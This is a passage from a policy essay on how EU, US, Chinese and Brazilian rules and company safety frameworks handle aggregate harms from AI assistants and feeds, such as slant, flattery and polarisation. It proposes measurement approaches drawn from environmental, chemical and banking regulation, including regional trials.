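A user threshold would also create a gap because it counts each model's users separately. If the threshold were 10 million, an assistant with 30 million users might divide them evenly among four models with the same slant, and each model would fall short at 7.5 million. The count would also miss a slant that rival companies' models share. And it ignores spillover to people who only read what a model wrote or see a feed that AI has arranged. Röttger and colleagues exclude these people because otherwise nearly every internet user would count.

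Röttger and colleagues have reservations about whether reach should trigger these duties at all. Including popular but less capable models would burden more companies and could draw attention away from what some people see as the gravest risks. Rules about bias could be politically contentious in places where people regard bias as a social rather than a technical question. Regulators would also need expertise in both kinds of risk. They leave others to weigh these tradeoffs, and do not address whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly user counts.

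They also checked whether the existing duties would help with a model classified partly for its reach. Protecting a model from theft does nothing about its biases, but a developer could include bias tests in the same risk report that covers weapons. They were assessing the Code's third draft, which listed risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination only "for potential consideration". The final Code's wording is somewhat firmer.

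### What companies track themselves

Leading developers publish frameworks describing the dangers they test for before releasing a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI was still applying this framework in August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model.

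To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021.

Some aggregate harms can still meet these criteria. Thousands of grave injuries could qualify even if they occurred one at a time, and so can a slow harm if nobody could feasibly repair it. But polarisation probably wouldn't qualify, because countries became polarised without advanced AI and could conceivably recover. A slight political slant wouldn't qualify either, since newspapers had slants long before 2021.

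OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in the 2025 version of its framework because it did not fit the criteria and because many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company instead relies on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. It also studies bias and users' emotional well-being outside the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the wider update divided safety experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but said OpenAI was still responsible too. He noted that the old framework's top level for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a harmful belief.

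OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the EU Code and Californian law. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

That is partly right, because nobody can observe an effect across millions of users before there are any. But OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring built to catch such campaigns looks for suspicious customers, so it would miss a slant in the answers ordinary customers receive.

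Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a threshold, though the company calls this exploratory too. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe harm on a large scale. The change may happen over several interactions, so Google DeepMind can count effects that build up in one user. In Axios's *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a spokesperson said the company had developed a new set of tests for this ability.

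But the change must be substantial, so a model that moved everyone's opinion by one point would probably stay below the threshold. Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, so somebody has to use the model to cause harm. The number of users matters mainly after a model has crossed the threshold, when the company considers how widely it plans to release the model. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, but none of them covers manipulation.

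| Framework | Where manipulation stands | Threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Outside the framework since April 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Listed as a systemic risk | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Listed as a form of misuse | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, leading to severe harm |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Listed as a high-risk capability | None yet |

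Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) suggests that the EU Code has some influence. Microsoft added manipulation to the framework in an update that followed the Code and two American state laws, and its definition closely resembles the Code's. The framework leaves risks that depend heavily on culture and context to Microsoft's general AI programme. All four documents either leave out manipulation or describe it as deliberate, so none gives a company a reason to measure an accidental slant.

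### "Single incident" in California and New York

California's law on advanced AI is narrower still. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and all developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, regardless of how many people use them.

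A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". Suppose an assistant contributed to 60 deaths in a year, each after a conversation with a different user. Those deaths would not meet the threshold, because no single incident would have killed more than one person. They would count if the assistant had instead helped one terrorist to kill 60 people with a chemical weapon.

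The Act does not define "single incident", so it is unclear whether a faulty update that harmed many users over the same four days would count as one incident or thousands. An earlier draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The longer phrase might have made it easier to add up connected harms.

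Even without these words, the law would not cover most aggregate harm. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Flattery and political slant are not on this list, and polarisation is neither an injury nor damage to property.

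Amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought in California's definition, including the requirement of a single incident, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendments in March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The case for concentrating on catastrophe

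Catastrophic risks can be irreversible, which is a good reason to deal with them first. In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users, but nobody can withdraw an engineered virus once it has spread. OpenAI defends its high bar for severity on similar grounds, saying it helps ensure that the worst risks receive enough attention.

The AI Office's staff also have limited time. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that its staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow frontier AI developments. If the same staff had to judge the political balance of every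 popular chatbot, they would have less time to assess risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

Catastrophic abilities are also easier to test for. Before a model is released, an expert can check whether it gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. No comparable test shows what a slight slant in its answers will do to a country over five years. A regulator who wanted to limit slant would also have to decide what counts as a neutral answer about abortion or immigration, and many people would not trust a government with that decision.

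The argument from reversibility has a weakness, however, because a company can correct a slant only if somebody notices it. Users noticed OpenAI's flattering update within days, but a milder version might have lasted for years. Röttger and colleagues' comparison is also relevant because the AI Act defines risk by probability as well as severity, so a lesser harm that is almost certain can deserve as much attention as a worse one that is very unlikely.

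These are good reasons to keep slant and flattery out of rules written for catastrophes, but they don't show that slant and flattery need no rules at all. The narrow approach is easiest to defend where another law covers the remaining harms. The Digital Services Act covers the effects of large feeds on elections and polarisation, at least on paper. For severe crises among an assistant's users, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, including deaths. The fourth premise is strongest for unplanned slant or mild flattery in conversations without web search. A developer that follows the Code has to consider whether such slant or flattery harms society, but can set it aside because less advanced models behave the same way.

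## Rules that would assess the combined effect

A law can miss aggregate harm because it doesn't cover the system, or because it covers the system but doesn't require anyone to measure the effect on the population. The Digital Services Act covers the largest feeds, yet platforms' published risk assessments contain no figure for polarisation. A proposed rule therefore has to specify which systems it would cover and what companies or regulators would have to find out.

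### A high-risk category for large feeds

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for Amendment 740, which would have added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to Annex III of the AI Act. Many critics of risk tiers want this change. Parliament justified it by the number of people who use such platforms and the platforms' influence on elections and public opinion. In another amendment, Parliament described a risk that was very likely to affect a group of people "with a low intensity over a long period of time".

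The proposed entry used the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, so a feed could have become high-risk simply by growing. Risk tiers can therefore include scale as a criterion, although the AI Act's high-risk tier mostly doesn't.

Legislators dropped the entry during negotiations on the final Act but kept the adjacent one, on systems intended to influence elections, as point 8(b). Under Recital 118, risk assessments that very large platforms carry out under the Digital Services Act are presumed to satisfy the AI Act's corresponding duties for AI built into those platforms, unless significant new systemic risks emerge.

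The critics may not have lost much. Under Parliament's version, platforms would have had to document their data, keep records, arrange human oversight and make their systems accurate and robust. A feed could meet the accuracy requirement by correctly predicting which insults a user will reply to. Parliament wanted the requirements to protect democracy as well as health and safety, but it did not ask anyone to measure wasted time, net shifts in votes or effects on non-users. The duties would have suited rare, severe cases best, because providers of high-risk systems must look for foreseeable dangers and report serious incidents. They would not have addressed shared errors in assistants, because the entry did not cover assistants.

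A platform might also have avoided the tier. Parliament's Annex III covered only systems that posed a significant risk, and a provider could notify the authorities that its system did not. The authorities would then have had three months to object. Meta could have cited the 2020 election studies to support such a notification.

Brazil's senators considered a similar category in bill 2338/2023. An earlier committee text listed as high-risk the large-scale, largely automated recommendation of content to maximise engagement and time spent. This defined feeds by what they optimise instead of by their size, so a platform could have tried to avoid the high-risk label by claiming to maximise satisfaction. On 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments, the Senate passed the bill without the entry (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Five days earlier, the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had cut several passages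 to secure a deal between government and opposition. According to Brasil de Fato, the two sides disagreed about requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. The deputies postponed their vote until after the October 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), and by then 37 other proposals were attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November. In its present form, it could help with one aggregate harm, because it would make AI developers pay rights holders, as Caldero (2026) notes in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. Deputies could also reopen the list of risks. *Pílulas de Conhecimento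 sobre IA* (2025), from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of more than 50 civil society groups, urges changes to it.

Choosing which lawful posts to put first resembles an editor's work, so a special legal category for feeds raises a free-speech objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. The Court explicitly left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave, which is close to pure engagement ranking. A law requiring platforms to measure their effects would be easier to defend than one dictating what they show, though even a reporting duty can push a company towards removing whatever officials dislike.

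### Duties triggered by influence or by users

China ties some legal duties directly to a service's social effect. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch and carry out a security assessment. The rules require regulators to grade services by factors that include their influence on opinion, their number of users and how far they intervene in users' behaviour. In 2023 China extended both requirements to generative AI services with the same capabilities.

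In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring providers of chatbots that imitate a human personality to carry out a security assessment once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The second figure is about 0.007% of China's population, whereas the Digital Services Act's threshold is about 10% of the EU's. The draft would also require providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which addresses harm that builds up in a single user.

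No single user threshold suits every form of harm. A low threshold makes sense for rare, severe cases. If a companion chatbot contributed to a crisis in one user in 10,000 each year, there would be about ten crises a year among 100,000 users, enough for an investigator to find a pattern. The same threshold would be far too low for election influence, since a service with so few users could hardly change a national result.

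In principle, China's trigger suits spillover and tipping points better than a user count does, because it depends on a service's power over society. A chatbot with only 20,000 users could have a large effect if they were all journalists. But the duties it triggers serve the state. The 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and they do not require a security assessment to include an estimate of polarisation or any published findings about it.

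Other countries could copy the trigger without the duties, but they would still need an official to decide which services can move public opinion. A government could use that power against a service that its critics rely on. User counts are cruder but much harder to abuse, which is a good reason to prefer them. The Digital Services Act uses them, and Röttger and colleagues propose them for AI models.

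### Precedents in environmental, chemical and banking law

Odum's marshes disappeared because officials looked at one small project at a time. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the effects of major projects before approving them. From 1978, regulations under the Act addressed the problem of small projects by requiring agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Under these regulations, cumulative impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". If developers had already drained 40% of a marsh, an agency could not treat a plan to drain another 1% as though the marsh were intact.

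That requirement is now much weaker. The Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulations, withdrew them in April 2025. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but it does not mention cumulative ones. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that agencies do not have to study the effects of separate projects.

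Smuha borrows three mechanisms from European environmental law. Companies would have to assess their systems' impact on society and let the public comment. Independent bodies would gather and publish information about that impact. Citizens would have the right to obtain information, take part in public decisions and go to court, without first proving that a system had harmed them personally. These rights would address her threshold problem, that people rarely sue over a small loss, and her knowledge gap problem, that people seldom know an AI system has affected them.

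Review before approval is hard to apply to software. A platform can change its ranking without the kind of permit a developer needs to drain a marsh, and may do so every week. The Council found in 2020 that federal environmental impact statements had taken four and a half years on average. Public hostility is also harder to measure than acres of marsh. Open access to the courts would let political campaigners sue over any ranking change that seemed to hurt their side. Smuha's proposal for independent monitoring avoids most of these problems.

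EU chemicals law uses quantity as a proxy for exposure. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, and the required tests become more demanding at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A similar law for AI assistants might require a company with a million users to publish its model's answers to standard political questions, and one with 50 million to follow a sample of users for a year. This would spare small companies the expense, and compliance would cost more only where a mistake would reach more people.

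But REACH counts each company's tonnes separately, so many small importers could together bring in a large amount of a substance that none of them has to register. It also assesses substances mostly one at a time, and EU regulators have debated for years how to allow for mixtures. REACH is therefore a weak precedent for assessing combined effects. Unlike a chemical, which behaves the same way in every tonne, an assistant gives answers that vary with the user and change with each new model. Bands would suit plain sums and rare severe cases, where harm grows roughly in line with use, better than tipping points.

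Banking has the closest parallel to shared error. Suppose ten banks hold the same bonds and the price falls. Each bank prudently sells some to protect itself, but the sales push the price down further and all ten lose more. A supervisor who checked the banks one by one could approve every sale. Since the financial crisis of 2008, macroprudential supervisors have therefore watched the system as a whole. When lending grows unusually fast, they can make all banks hold extra capital, even though no one bank caused the boom. Under international guidance, the recommended buffer starts when the ratio of total credit to GDP is 2 percentage points above its long-term trend and reaches its maximum at 10 points. The largest banks hold more capital at all times because their failure would do more damage to others.

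Bank supervisors also run stress tests, which apply the same hypothetical recession to all the banks and look at their combined losses. A regulator could similarly put the same thousand questions to all the popular assistants every few months and publish how often they made the same mistake. The regulator would need to use accounts with different histories, since assistants adapt to their users.

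The parallel with financial regulation fails when supervisors have to decide how to respond. Financial supervisors can see loans on balance sheets and know from past crises what a credit boom can lead to, but nobody has a comparable record of what follows a two-point rise in affective polarisation. Platforms also cannot use capital reserves to make up for a lost election, as banks can to absorb loan losses.

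### Trials on whole regions

Regulators could fill part of this gap with experiments on groups, since trials on individual users miss effects that spread from one person to another. Companies often release features in some regions before others. A regulator could require a large platform to randomize that order, and researchers could then compare regions that have a feature with regions that don't have it yet. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data but doesn't include a power to require randomized releases.

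People in one region resemble each other because they share local news, employers and weather, so each extra person there adds less information than a person chosen from the whole country. Let *m* be the number of people measured in each region and *r* the correlation between two people in the same region. The design effect, by which a researcher must divide the sample size, is:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

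If a trial has 200 regions with 10,000 users each, and *r* is only 0.001, the design effect, calculated the same way as for shared error, is 1 + 9,999 × 0.001, or about 11. The two million users therefore give the precision of about 182,000 independent people.

The loss hardly matters here. Suppose half the regions get a less divisive ranking and researchers measure the thermometer gap, which has a standard deviation of 35 points. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two halves.

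| Correlation within a region | People surveyed | Design effect | Equivalent independent sample | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 11 | 182,000 | ±0.3 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 1.2 | 33,400 | ±0.8 |
| 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 101 | 19,800 | ±1.0 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 3.0 | 13,400 | ±1.2 |

Surveying 200 people in each region would therefore usually detect an effect as large as the 1.5 points in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge if the correlation within regions were 0.001, but the trial could easily miss that effect if the correlation were 0.01. Surveying more people in the same regions soon adds little precision. With a correlation of 0.001, 200 regions can never give more precision than about 200,000 independent people, so a researcher who wants more would need to add regions.

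The survey should include residents who don't use the feed, because any difference among them must be spillover. A regional trial would pick up hostility that passes between neighbours and colleagues, but it would miss changes in the national news, which reaches every region. Friendships across regional borders would also make the effect look smaller.

The comparison ends once every region has the new feature, so a platform would have to keep some regions on the older version for years to find slow effects. Companies can run experiments this long when they choose to. Facebook has kept a small random group of users without adverts since 2013, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no difference in how much people with and without adverts valued the service. Because that group consists of scattered individuals, studying it could not reveal spillover, but a platform could keep whole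 towns on an older version in the same way.

Consent is a problem. Platforms already test rankings on people without asking, but many people would object more strongly if a government ordered a trial that might alter their politics. Publishing the plan in advance, avoiding election campaigns and testing only rankings that the company might use anyway would reduce the objection, though not remove it.

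### Several companies at once

Kommerskollegium points out that combined effects are hard to attribute to a single company or breach of the law. A regional trial helps when one product causes most of the effect, but it can give misleading results when products replace each other.

Suppose two feeds each raise a country's thermometer gap by five points when used alone, and the gap is no higher when people use both. A trial that removes only one feed would show no effect, because its users would move to the other. Each company could truthfully report that its product makes no difference, like Parfit's two gunmen, even though the gap would be five points smaller if neither feed existed. The example is plausible because the University of Chicago students who gave up TikTok and Instagram spent most of the time they saved on other social apps.

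To measure the combined effect of two platforms' feeds, a regulator would have to change both in the same regions at the same time, which no company can arrange alone. It would then have to divide the responsibility. Bank supervisors can require every bank to hold more capital without proving which of them caused a boom, and a regulator could likewise require all large platforms to offer a less divisive ranking. That would be unfair to a platform whose ranking was already harmless, so such a platform should be exempt if its own trial shows good results.

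### Matching the measurement to the harm

No single measurement would find all five forms of aggregate harm.

| Measurement | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on individual users | Plain sums, such as wasted time | Spillover |
| Trial on regions | Plain sums, local spillover and net shifts in votes | Changes in national media; very rare cases |
| Regions kept on an older version for years | Slow effects | Effects that began before the trial |
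| The same questions put to many assistants | Shared errors | Whether people act on the answers |
| Incident reports, with review of each case | Rare severe cases | How many would have happened anyway |

Regional trials are not enough on their own because they can miss rare harms. Suppose 30 people in every 100,000 are hospitalized with psychosis each year, and a trial compares a million users of a new assistant with a million people who don't have it. Each group would have about 300 admissions, and chance alone could produce a difference of 50. If the assistant caused one extra admission per 100,000 users, the ten extra cases would be too few to detect. A doctor who read hospitalized patients' conversations with the assistant might notice a pattern much sooner.

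For elections, a trial can measure how far a feed moves votes in one direction, and the regulator can compare that shift with the margins in past elections. A net shift of 0.4 percentage points would not change the result of most races, but if one race in 50 is closer than that, the regulator can judge the risk before such a race occurs.

Publishing indicators would cost less than running trials. A national statistics office could track visits to news sites, the number of new answers on public forums and the thermometer gap, which is how much more warmly people rate their own party than the opposing one. These figures alone cannot identify a cause, and they become less reliable once companies have to meet a target. For example, a platform could lower measured polarisation by hiding all political posts, including those that help people decide how to vote. Indicators are safer as a guide to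 what to investigate than as legal limits.

In response to the complaint that such rules would stifle innovation, Kommerskollegium compares AI with medicines, food additives and financial products, which companies must assess for risk before selling. It argues that these duties steered innovation towards safer products without preventing it. The comparison is partly fair, but regulation does delay useful medicines, and a drug trial has a definite outcome to measure. The direct cost need not be high. A survey of 40,000 people at €20 an interview would cost €800,000, which is little for a company with tens of millions of users in the EU.

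Delaying a product can be a greater burden than running the survey. If a trial kept an assistant from a million people for six months, and it would have saved each of them a minute a day, they would lose about 340 person-years. That loss may be justified by evidence about a product that 100 million people will use for years, but it would not be justified for a minor layout change. Regulators should therefore reserve regional trials for large changes to ranking or to an assistant's default behaviour.

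Work on small effects could also take the AI Office's staff away from catastrophic risks. The 2026 amendments make this more likely because staff must supervise many general-purpose systems as well as the AI in very large platforms, as IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* describes. A separate body could measure these effects instead. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system for dangers, can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot give orders to banks. A body with similar powers over feeds and assistants could publish its findings on polarisation or shared errors without any authority to decide what people see.
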